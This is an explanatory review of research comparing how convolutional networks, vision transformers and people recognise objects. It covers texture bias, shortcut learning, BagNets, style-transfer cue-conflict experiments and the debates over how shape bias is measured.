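# Texture, shortcuts and pixel patterns: how deep networks and people differ in what they use to see

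## Visual cues, neural networks and comparisons with people

Object recognition is the task of naming what an image shows. People do it at a glance. Artificial neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples by adjusting their internal numbers, now do it about as accurately on ordinary photographs. Since the late 2010s, much research has examined whether networks and people do it in the same way.

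A cue is a property of an image that carries information about what the image shows. A photograph of a cat on a sofa may contain several. The outline, with its pointed ears and tail, could identify the cat, and so could the arrangement of its eyes, nose and mouth. A small patch of striped fur might be enough even without an outline, and the fur's colour would at least narrow the choice. The sofa helps too, because cats lie on sofas more often than many other animals do. There may also be faint regularities in the pixel values that are nearly invisible to people but correlate with pictures of cats.

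### From pixels to an answer

A network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional network (CNN) passes small filters, for example 3 by 3 pixels, over this grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the values under it by the same learned weights and adds the products, so its output is high where the image matches the pattern in the weights, such as an edge between dark and light. Further layers each apply filters to the outputs of the layer before, and the last layer turns the result into a score for each possible label.

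The receptive field of a unit (one of the numbers computed along the way) is the part of the image that can influence it. In the first layer, it is 3 by 3 pixels. A second-layer unit takes input from a 3 by 3 block of first-layer outputs, so its receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels. The field keeps growing in later layers, and units near the top of a deep network can draw on most or all of the image, though training does not necessarily lead them to do so. To find out how well a network can perform using only small regions, researchers have built CNNs in which the field stops growing early. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) used one of these, BagNet-33, as a probe. BagNet-33 is a version of the common 50-layer network ResNet-50 with most of the 3 by 3 filters cut down to 1 by 1, and none of its units has a receptive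 field larger than 33 by 33 pixels.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and then updates each list in every layer with a weighted mixture of all the others. From the first layer on, fur in one corner can therefore affect how the network processes an ear in the opposite corner. ViTs are now the dominant design for the image-processing part of larger systems, as Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) note in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*.

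Those larger systems include vision-language models (VLMs), which relate images to text. Some VLMs, such as CLIP, only measure how well an image and a text match. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and captions into lists of numbers of the same length, and is trained to bring the lists for a picture and its own caption close together. To label the cat, one checks whether the picture's list is closer to the list for "a photo of a cat" or to the list for the same phrase with another animal. Other VLMs feed the processed image into a language model, which writes a description or answers a question about it.

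Most networks in the early studies learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 2012 competition version has over a million training images in 1,000 categories. Many of the categories are narrow, and more than a hundred are dog breeds. A classifier produces a score z_i for each label i. The softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable label is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five most probable.

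### Terms for the cues

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics stay roughly the same from place to place, such as fur or brickwork. By this definition, a single bottle is an object, but a picture filled with bottles side by side is a texture, even though each bottle has a shape.

Shape needs to be divided into local shape, global shape and configuration. Local shape means the contours within a small part of an object, such as the curve of one ear. Global shape is the form of the whole object, including the contours inside its outline as well as its silhouette. Configuration is the spatial arrangement of the parts. For example, a cat's face with the mouth above the eyes has the right parts in the wrong configuration.

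A feature here is something a network computes from the pixels, whether or not people have a name for it. A shortcut feature predicts the label on the training data and on tests drawn from the same source, but fails when conditions change. If every cat in the training set lay on a sofa, for example, the sofa would be a shortcut feature. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, computed to alter a network's answer.

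### Why equal accuracy does not show equal strategy

On unmodified ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad categories, people and CNNs both score about 96%, according to *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), though the human figure rests on two observers. Equal scores don't show that two systems do the task in the same way. In the cat photograph, all the cues point to "cat", so a system that used any one of them would get it right.

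In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons as a toy example of the problem. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on new images from the same source, so accuracy on those images can't show which rule the network learned. When the stars and moons swapped positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

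Funke and colleagues made line drawings in which one main contour was either closed or open, with shorter stray lines scattered around it. People picked out the image with the closed contour 88% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on the task classified 99.95% of the images correctly. The network's accuracy depended partly on how the lines were drawn, so it was not enough to show that the network had learned the concept of a closed contour. When the drawings were varied without retraining the network, it coped with extra edges and some curved contours, but changing the line width or colour reduced its accuracy almost to chance. People still scored about 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

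BagNet-33 reached close to 90% on the original drawings, although its 33-pixel windows give it no means of following a contour all the way around. It could exploit an unintended cue: the stray lines were all made of long segments, so a loose end on a short segment showed that the main contour was open. ResNet-50 probably did not use this cue, at least not heavily, because it still did well on drawings with shorter stray segments, where BagNet-33 failed. It is not known what ResNet-50 did use.

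To find out which cue a person or network is using, an experimenter has to separate cues that normally agree. One way is to set two cues against each other. Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks a cat with the skin of an elephant and asked for a single answer, and the networks tended to choose the elephant. Another way is to remove a cue, for instance by filling the cat's outline with black or reducing the photograph to edges. But a network trained on photographs has not been exposed to silhouettes, so its accuracy may fall because the image is unfamiliar and not because the texture is missing. This concern led to the conflict images. The third way is to change the conditions, as with the relocated stars and the recoloured lines, but this can only expose a shortcut that the experimenter has thought of.

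Checking whether two systems err on the same images is more informative than comparing how often they err. Shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy, but even perfect agreement would not prove that the systems have one. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that work by different steps and always return the same list.

### The standard experiment with people

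Comparing people with networks requires both to do the same task, but ImageNet's 1,000 labels would mostly test whether people know fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of terrier. Someone who sees a German shepherd normally says "dog". In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) therefore took everyday categories from another image collection, MS COCO, and found the ImageNet labels belonging under each by using WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of which other things. They kept 16 categories that were unambiguous and had enough images: five animals (cat, dog, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock and keyboard). Random guessing would be correct 1 time in 16, or 6.25%.

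An ImageNet network still produces 1,000 probabilities. The experimenters ignore those for labels outside the 16 categories, combine the rest within each category, and take the category with the highest result as the network's answer. In 2018 they added the probabilities, but in *Beyond accuracy* they averaged them, which they describe as the optimal choice. If a network spreads its probability evenly over all labels, adding makes "dog" the answer because ImageNet has so many breeds, an advantage that averaging removes.

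A human trial lasts 2.2 seconds. The participant sits in a dark room with their head on a chin rest and looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds (ms). The image then appears for 200 ms, filling about three degrees of the visual field, and is replaced by a patch of random noise for 200 ms. The participant then has 1,500 ms to click on one of 16 icons, guessing if necessary. The main text of the elephant-skin study gives the image duration as 300 ms and the appendix gives it as 200 ms, but only 200 ms is consistent with the stated total of 2.2 seconds.

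The noise patch, called a mask, is meant to make the way people and CNNs process the image more alike. In a standard CNN, information runs one way, from pixels to label. Brains also have feedback connections from later visual areas to earlier ones, which can revise a first impression if given time. A mask shown soon after the image disrupts this revision by giving the early areas something else to respond to. *Beyond core object recognition* reports that masking impaired people's recognition of partly hidden objects but made no significant difference to brain signals for objects in full view. That fits the idea that the first forward pass is enough for easy images. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) is also consistent with this idea, reporting that people can categorise a new scene in under 150 ms and that a mask arriving about 30 ms after the scene leaves their fastest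 correct responses essentially unaffected.

A mask that arrives after 200 ms may not shut out feedback. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reports that studies of this kind usually show the mask 25 to 150 ms after the image. In *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, Zhaoping (2026) studied an illusion in which a pair of dots, one black and one white, seems tilted at right angles to its true tilt. People normally experience it only away from the centre of gaze, but it also appeared at the centre when a mask cut viewing to 20 ms or less. In Zhaoping's fitted model, perception depends mostly on the forward pass below about 20 ms and mostly on feedback above about 30 ms. If something similar holds for photographs of animals and furniture, the 200 ms display leaves plenty of time for feedback. But this is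 one study of one illusion, and seeing the tilt of two dots is very different from choosing among 16 categories. It is safer to say, as Geirhos and colleagues do, that the mask minimises feedback as far as such methods allow.

The design also has drawbacks. In daily life people move their eyes, look again, and take as long as they like, but a brief display prevents this. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) cites earlier psychology research finding that short exposure abolishes exact counting and the item-by-item search that joins a colour to the right shape. Funke and colleagues point out that networks have no equivalent of the time limit. Networks also lack the lifetime of seeing that a participant brings to the laboratory. The 16 icons limit what participants can report, since someone who saw a cat made of elephant skin has to click "cat" or "elephant". The standard experiment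 therefore measures rapid sorting, which is only part of human vision.

### Why the difference matters

One practical reason to compare networks with people is that people predict a system's failures from their own. Anyone who recognises pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays should recognise it in another's, so it seems reasonable to expect a classifier that does well at several hospitals to do well at the next. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier whose accuracy was surprisingly low at new hospitals. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. Nobody had reason to expect this failure because no radiologist would have failed in that way.

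The other reason is scientific. Neuroscientists use CNNs as models of human object recognition, in part because their internal activity predicts the responses of neurons in visual areas of the brain. A network that recognises cats by their fur could still help predict some neural responses, but it would be a poor explanation of how people recognise cats, however accurate it was. Wen and colleagues raise the same doubt about current VLMs and whole scenes, where the task includes working out which objects matter to the picture's meaning as well as identifying them.

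## Local texture as a basis for recognising objects

A network can recognise cats by their fur only if local detail such as fur is enough to tell one category from another. On ImageNet, such detail is very nearly enough. Some of the first evidence for this came as a by-product of work on generating textures.

### Describing a texture without positions

Two photographs of the same pebble beach have the same texture, although no pebble is in the same place in both. A numerical description of the texture therefore has to leave out where things are. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) built such a description from VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN trained on ImageNet.

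Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, which holds the filter's output at every position in the image. Let F_ik be the output of filter i at position k. For every pair of filters i and j, Gatys and colleagues computed

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

The table of these sums is the layer's Gram matrix. An entry is large when its two filters respond strongly at the same positions. If one filter responds to dark curved edges and another to grey speckle, a large entry for that pair means that curved edges and speckle tend to occur together, as they do on pebbles.

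Each entry in the matrix is a sum over positions, so it does not depend on their order. Suppose the two filters output 2 and 3 at one position, and 4 and 1 at another. The entry is 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10, and it is still 10 if the two positions are swapped. The matrix therefore records which features occur together, but not where.

To generate a new texture, the method starts from random noise and computes its Gram matrices. It then adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce the squared difference between these matrices and those of the original image. Matching only the lowest layer gave results little better than noise. Matching layers up to the fourth of the network's five pooling stages (steps that shrink the feature maps) produced textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. When the original was an ordinary photograph, the method preserved small pieces of it but lost their overall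 arrangement.

The method also failed on very regular structures such as brick walls, where the position of one brick largely fixes the position of the next. *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (2018) likewise reports that the Gram matrix did not capture structure that extends across an image, while two alternative correlation matrices reproduced it.

Gatys and colleagues then tested how well the object in a photograph can be identified from a Gram matrix of the network's features, which discards their positions. They computed the matrices for ImageNet images and trained a linear classifier on them, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the matrix entries. With the matrix from the last pooling layer, top-5 accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

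This does not yet prove that small patches are enough. By the last pooling layer of VGG-19, the receptive field is wider than the 224-pixel image, so a single feature could in principle respond to an entire cat. A little information about position also remains, because some feature maps respond only along the edges of the image. A stricter test requires a network that cannot combine distant parts of the image.

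### Networks limited to small patches

BagNet-33, which Funke and colleagues used as a probe, is one of three networks that Brendel and Bethge (2019) presented in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They capped the networks' receptive fields at 9, 17 and 33 pixels. The smallest patch covers about 0.16% of a 224-pixel image and the largest about 2.2%.

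A BagNet turns each patch into 2,048 numbers and applies a linear classifier to them, which yields a score for each of the 1,000 classes. It then averages the scores over all P patches. If s_c(x_p) is the score that patch x_p contributes to class c, the score for the whole image is

z_c = (1/P) Σ_p s_c(x_p)

and the softmax function turns these averages into probabilities. The patches work like voters whose ballots count equally wherever they live. A picture of five loose wheels would therefore give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle, since the frame and saddle have no effect on what the wheels contribute. The name comes from older "bag of features" methods, which counted local features as one might count the words in a document. Those methods reached at most about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

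Geirhos and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy of 70.0% with 9-pixel patches, 80.3% with 17-pixel patches and 86.4% with 33-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge report slightly higher figures for the two larger sizes, 80.5% and 87.6%. Patches of 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

Because the patch scores are added together, one can trace every answer to the patches responsible. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They identified book jackets mainly by the lettering, and so confused them with printed T-shirts and websites. Much of the evidence lay along the contours of objects, and for animals the eyes and legs mattered. Local information therefore includes more than texture, because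 a patch can contain an eye or the curve of an ear.

To test whether ordinary networks also work this way, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with the texture synthesis method. The accuracy of VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also replaced patches of images with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If distant parts of an image contribute independently, the separate changes in a class's score should add up to the combined change. For VGG-16, the sum nearly matched the combined change when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart.

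Networks deeper than VGG-16 showed stronger interactions between distant parts of an image. The scrambling test was inconclusive for these networks because the texture synthesis method does not work well with ResNets. However, covering the patches that a BagNet relied on also sharply reduced ResNet-50's confidence, so the same image regions mattered to both kinds of network. Voting by local patches therefore approximates VGG-16 well but only partly explains the deeper networks that followed it.

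### Local contours and global shape

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested whether any local information that networks use includes shape. They used VGG-19 and, in some experiments, AlexNet. They first filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, for example covering a teapot in golf-ball dimples.

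VGG-19's first answer matched the shape for only 5 of the 40 images and the texture for only 4. The texture label was more probable than the shape label for 23 images, and less probable for the other 17. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same group, says that the networks classified such images by texture, but a split of 23 to 17 is too even to support that. The type of object made a much larger difference. The shape label was the more probable of the two for 14 of 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of 20 animals. One possible reason is that sofas come in many fabrics, whereas a leopard's coat varies little.

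Further tests removed the usual texture without substituting that of another animal or object:

- **Glass figurines.** Neither network's first answer was correct for any of 20 figurines. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for two, and AlexNet for none.
- **Outline drawings.** Again there were no correct first answers, this time for 40 drawings. "Envelope" was among VGG-19's top five for 19 of them, perhaps because envelopes also combine white areas with thin dark lines.
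- **Black silhouettes.** VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 of 40 silhouettes, and AlexNet for 15. When the silhouettes were white on black, the count fell to seven.

The results on silhouettes are hard to explain without some use of shape, since silhouettes contain no surface detail. The errors suggest that the shape information was local. VGG-19 labelled a bear drawn with mostly straight edges "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". The bear's overall form was very different from a warplane's, but it had similar pieces of contour.

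Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise and altered them in two ways. In one version, they moved the parts around, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. VGG-19 still had the correct label in its top five for five of the six. Ten people who viewed the scrambled figures for one second named about 28% of them, according to the item-by-item results, compared with 97% of intact silhouettes. In the other, they replaced the smooth contour with a sawtooth edge but kept the overall form. The network no longer gave any correct answers, but people had no difficulty.

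Baker and colleagues conclude from these results that the networks had access to local shape but none to global shape. The claim about local shape is well supported, but the claim about global shape rests on six images. Even on those, VGG-19 gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability, on average, when the parts were in their proper places. The experiments also tested how the networks used shape after ordinary training, so they don't show what the networks could learn from other images.

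### The cue-conflict experiment

One drawback of using the re-textured silhouettes to test preference was that VGG-19 usually gave neither of the two expected answers. Geirhos and colleagues wanted images in which both cues were strong. They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 categories in the standard experiment, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. They used only photographs that all four networks in the study classified correctly, so that a failure on a combined image could not be due to a network's inability to recognise one of the originals.

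They combined the photographs using style transfer, an extension of the texture synthesis described above. The algorithm adjusts an image until its Gram matrices approach those of the texture photograph, while keeping the features at each position close to those of the object photograph. One result was the cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

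The study paired each of 16 shape categories with each of 16 texture categories and used five images of each pair, 1,280 in total. The analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, leaving 1,200. Ten people viewed the full set under the standard conditions. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer, and the instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The whole study included nine experiments, with 97 observers and 48,560 trials.

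The measure of preference is the shape bias. If N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape category and N_texture the number that match the texture category,

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (another early CNN), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The preference for texture also appeared in much deeper networks and in a very compact one. It was not specific to ImageNet, since it also appeared in a network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection.

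The shape bias formula excludes answers that match neither category, and there can be many. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained their own ResNet-50 and tested it on the same images. It gave the shape category for 11.7% of them, the texture category for 48.4%, and neither for the remaining 39.9%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. A shape bias near 20% does not necessarily mean that a network gives the texture category for 80% of images.

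The ranking of the networks is also less certain than the gap between them and people. The figures for AlexNet and VGG-16 came from versions built with the Caffe software library. The same research group later obtained 25.3% and 9.2%, respectively, with versions from another library, PyTorch. Details of training can evidently shift the result by more than 15 points, but not enough to bring any of these networks near the human figure of 95.9%.

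In control experiments, people told to ignore texture responded almost exactly as they had under neutral instructions. Even when asked to ignore shape and report the texture, people still showed a substantial shape bias. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that people named the texture category correctly on only 14.2% of trials, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing. The human figure of 95.9% may therefore reflect how hard the textures were to name at a glance, as well as a preference for shape.

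In another control, Geirhos and colleagues cut pieces of texture to the outline of an object, much as Baker and colleagues had done. People again favoured shape, and the networks preferred texture less strongly than they had with style transfer. Geirhos and colleagues considered these images harder to interpret because they don't cleanly separate shape from texture. Even so, the size of a network's texture bias depends on the method used to make the images, and other researchers have since disputed whether style transfer separates the cues cleanly either.

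### Training with uninformative texture

If networks rely on texture because it predicts the label, removing that relationship from the training images should change what they learn. Geirhos and colleagues did this by creating Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph takes on the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. One photograph of a lemur might acquire the brushwork of a seascape, and the next might look like a charcoal sketch. The outlines and larger forms mostly survive, but texture no longer reliably predicts the category. The researchers used a faster style-transfer method than the one behind the cue-conflict images, so that a network trained on the new dataset could not do well on the cue-conflict test simply by adapting to the quirks of one method.

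Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same in both cases, so it had not forced the preference for texture.

BagNets provided a check on whether recognising objects in the stylised images required more than local texture. After training on these images, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy on them, compared with 48.9% for BagNet-33, 29.3% for BagNet-17 and 10.0% for BagNet-9. BagNet-9 had reached 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. Patches of 9 pixels were therefore almost useless on the stylised images, but patches of 33 pixels still supported correct top-5 answers on almost half of them, presumably because patches of that size contain pieces of contour that the new style leaves in place. Stylised training removes texture as a useful cue but does not force a network to use global shape for everything.

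The network trained on stylised images also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whereas a network trained only on ordinary photographs reached 16.4% on stylised ones. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape-based features carry over well to natural images. But the comparison is uneven because their stylised networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

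They then compared four ways of training ResNet-50. The third column of the table gives the score for detection, which means drawing a box around each object and naming it. This score is the mean average precision on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, and higher is better. The last column gives the corruption error, for which lower is better, on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog.

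| Training images | ImageNet top-1 | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then further training on ImageNet | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Training on stylised and ordinary images together lowered the error for 13 of the 15 kinds of image damage, although the network had not trained on any of that damage. After further training on ordinary images, the network was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network and had the best detection score.

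It is less clear that the stronger shape bias caused the improvement. Training on stylised images alone produced a shape bias of 81%, but it left the detection score unchanged and made the average corruption error slightly worse. That network handled noise better than the standard network, with an error of 71.2 against 79.8 for Gaussian noise (random speckle added to each pixel). It handled blur much worse, with an error of 88.8 against 74.7 for out-of-focus images, and it also did worse on changes of brightness and JPEG compression. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges, which blur removes. The greater variety of training images could explain part of the benefit of joint training, regardless of its effect on shape bias.

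### Where the preference for texture comes from

Training on paintings showed that the bias could change, but children don't learn about cats by seeing them painted in every style. Hermann and colleagues looked for causes in how networks are ordinarily trained. They first checked whether shape is inherently harder for CNNs to learn than texture. In one test, they used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from many small Ts. They trained networks from scratch to name either the large letter, which stood for shape, or the small one, which stood for texture.

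AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training to learn the large letters than the small ones. BagNet-17, which cannot process a large letter as a whole, learned the small ones better. Ordinary CNNs can therefore learn shape, so Hermann and colleagues then examined what happens during training on ImageNet.

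#### Cropping and other changes to the images

Standard training takes a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. This gives the network more varied images and usually improves accuracy. But a small crop of a cat may leave out its ears, legs and outline while keeping plenty of fur, so texture becomes a more dependable cue than shape.

Replacing the random crops with a fixed central crop raised the shape bias of all four networks tested, including ResNet-50 (from 19.5% to 28.4%) and AlexNet (from 28.2% to 37.5%). The fixed crop also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

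Like cropping, other changes to the training images are called augmentation. Distorting the colours, blurring the image and adding noise each raised ResNet-50's shape bias when applied to half the training images. These changes make local detail less reliable but leave the object's form mostly recognisable. Rotating the image by quarter turns did not raise shape bias, and blanking out a square region had little effect. The changes that raised shape bias also worked in combination, as the table shows. Each row adds one change to those above it, and the two middle columns give percentages of all cue-conflict images.

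| Change to the training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
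| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of answers that matched neither cue was about 40% at the start and 38% at the end, so shape bias rose mainly because shape answers replaced texture answers. The final network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of the ImageNet categories, rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points. Texture is useful for classifying ordinary photographs, which include those of a hundred dog breeds.

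#### Training objective and architecture

Hermann and colleagues tested networks that had first learned without labels, to see whether the labels themselves were responsible. Some networks learned to identify whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Others were trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph. The researchers then froze the convolutional layers, trained the last part of each network on ImageNet labels, and measured the shape bias.

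A ResNet-50 trained with labels throughout had a shape bias of 21.9% in this comparison. Learning to tell how far an image had been rotated raised it to 32.3%. That makes sense for textures that look much the same at any orientation, since they don't help with this task. SimCLR gave 37.0%, but it also uses colour distortion and blur, and a network trained with labels on the same augmentation had a shape bias of 40.4%. SimCLR's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from the altered images and little, if at all, from learning without labels. Another task without labels lowered the shape bias to 14.4%, so learning without labels doesn't always raise it.

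Architecture mattered too, though usually less. AlexNet tended to give more shape answers than ResNet-50 when both were trained with the same objective. Among 16 high-performing networks trained with the same settings, those with better ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias. Replacing convolution in a ResNet-50 with a local form of attention, the weighted mixing used in vision transformers, made little difference to shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%).

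Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system showed no consistent advantage in shape bias. CORnet-R, which has feedback-like recurrent connections, had a shape bias of 36.7%. Brain-Score rates how well a network predicts brain recordings and behaviour in object recognition. CORnet-S had the highest Brain-Score of the three, but its shape bias was only 20.3%.

#### Shape information inside the network

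A network that classifies an image by its texture may still have information about shape. Hermann and colleagues fed cue-conflict images to networks already trained on ImageNet and recorded the networks' internal activity. They then trained a separate linear classifier to identify the shape or the texture from that activity.

At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Near the end of ResNet-50, it identified texture with 80.9% accuracy but could still identify shape with 66.2%. In both networks, shape accuracy fell in the steps that followed. The next step in ResNet-50 averages each feature over all positions, which discards spatial arrangement much as the sum in a Gram matrix does.

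This qualifies Baker and colleagues' conclusion. Shape information was present in these networks, but it had limited influence on their answers. The decoding test does not show how much of that information concerned the whole form of an object and how much came from pieces of contour.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data are the main source of texture bias. Their comparisons support this explanation better than one based on convolution or on learning from labels. But the best of their networks still had a shape bias of 62.2%, against 95.9% for people, and the augmentations they tried only roughly imitate human visual experience. Some later networks, trained on far larger image collections, have come much closer to the human level of shape bias.

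### Network textures and human texture perception

Saying that a network relies on texture suggests that it uses the same textures that people notice. Gatys and colleagues had some grounds for thinking so, since images with matching Gram matrices looked alike to people. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) asked the harder question of whether Gram matrices also group different textures as people do.

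They used 5,640 photographs from the Describable Textures Dataset, which human annotators had assigned to 47 texture classes such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy". For each photograph they computed Gram matrices at five depths in 12 CNNs, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and several ResNets. An algorithm then grouped the photographs into 47 clusters by the distances between their matrices, without using the human labels.

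Mutual information measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. People distinguish 47 equally common classes in these photographs, so perfect agreement between clusters and labels would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best result was about 2.7 bits, roughly what one would gain from sorting the photographs perfectly into six or seven equal groups.

Agreement generally improved in deeper layers, but each network's best result did not correlate significantly with its average Brain-Score for vision, which measures how well it models the visual system (correlation −0.13, p = 0.68). Separate scores for brain activity, behaviour and four visual areas showed no significant correlation either. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to reach significance, so a moderate relationship is still possible.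 Five of the networks are ResNets of different depths, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

The labels and the clustering method also limit the findings. People may perceive differences between textures that the 47 words do not capture, and a network may hold information that simple distances between Gram matrices do not reveal, so De Paolis and colleagues plan to test more elaborate texture descriptions. So far, matching Gram matrices can make two textures look alike, but the distance between unmatched matrices poorly predicts how people group them. A good Brain-Score for object recognition did not predict which networks came closest to human judgements of texture.

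## Disputes over how texture reliance is measured

Critics have raised several objections to the cue-conflict experiment, and some conclude that CNNs trained on ImageNet have no inherent texture bias. Most of the objections concern the images. For example, style transfer alters the whole picture, so in the image of a cat with elephant skin, elephant texture also fills the background. Other objections concern how people gave their answers and how the shape bias formula works.

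### Texture outside the object

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, painted the background of each cue-conflict image white and kept the object's texture. The same standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4% on the original images and 66.3% on the altered ones.

They then shrank the objects. Halving an object's width and height leaves a quarter of the area for texture but half the contour length, so they expected the balance to move further towards shape. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the two before them and give percentages of all images.

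| Images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue-conflict images | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

Removing the background turned many texture answers into shape answers. But between the last two rows, shape bias rose slightly even though the network gave fewer shape answers, because its texture answers fell by a larger proportion.

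A white background also makes an object's outline stand out, which might by itself increase shape bias. But much of the effect remained when landscape photographs replaced the white background, with shape bias at 55.2%.

These results seem to contradict earlier controls by Baker and colleagues, and later by Geirhos and colleagues, that cut textures to the outline of an object. Those images also had plain backgrounds, yet the networks still tended towards texture. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes and mouth, which style transfer preserves and a filled silhouette lacks. This is plausible, and it means the masked images contain more shape information as well as less texture.

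The background explains much of ResNet-50's low score, but not why people scored so differently. People saw the same images, covered in the same texture, and still chose the shape. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its background. If so, some of their apparent preference for texture is a failure to work out which part of the image is the object.

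### Signal strength

Wolff and Wolff also tested a more general idea, that networks prefer whichever cue has the stronger signal. They drew ten simple features: three shapes (a square, a triangle and a plus sign), three patterns (banded, blocky and wavy) and circles in four colours. Each class paired two features side by side on a black background. Each training set had five classes, with each feature in exactly one class, and nine such sets covered all 45 possible pairs.

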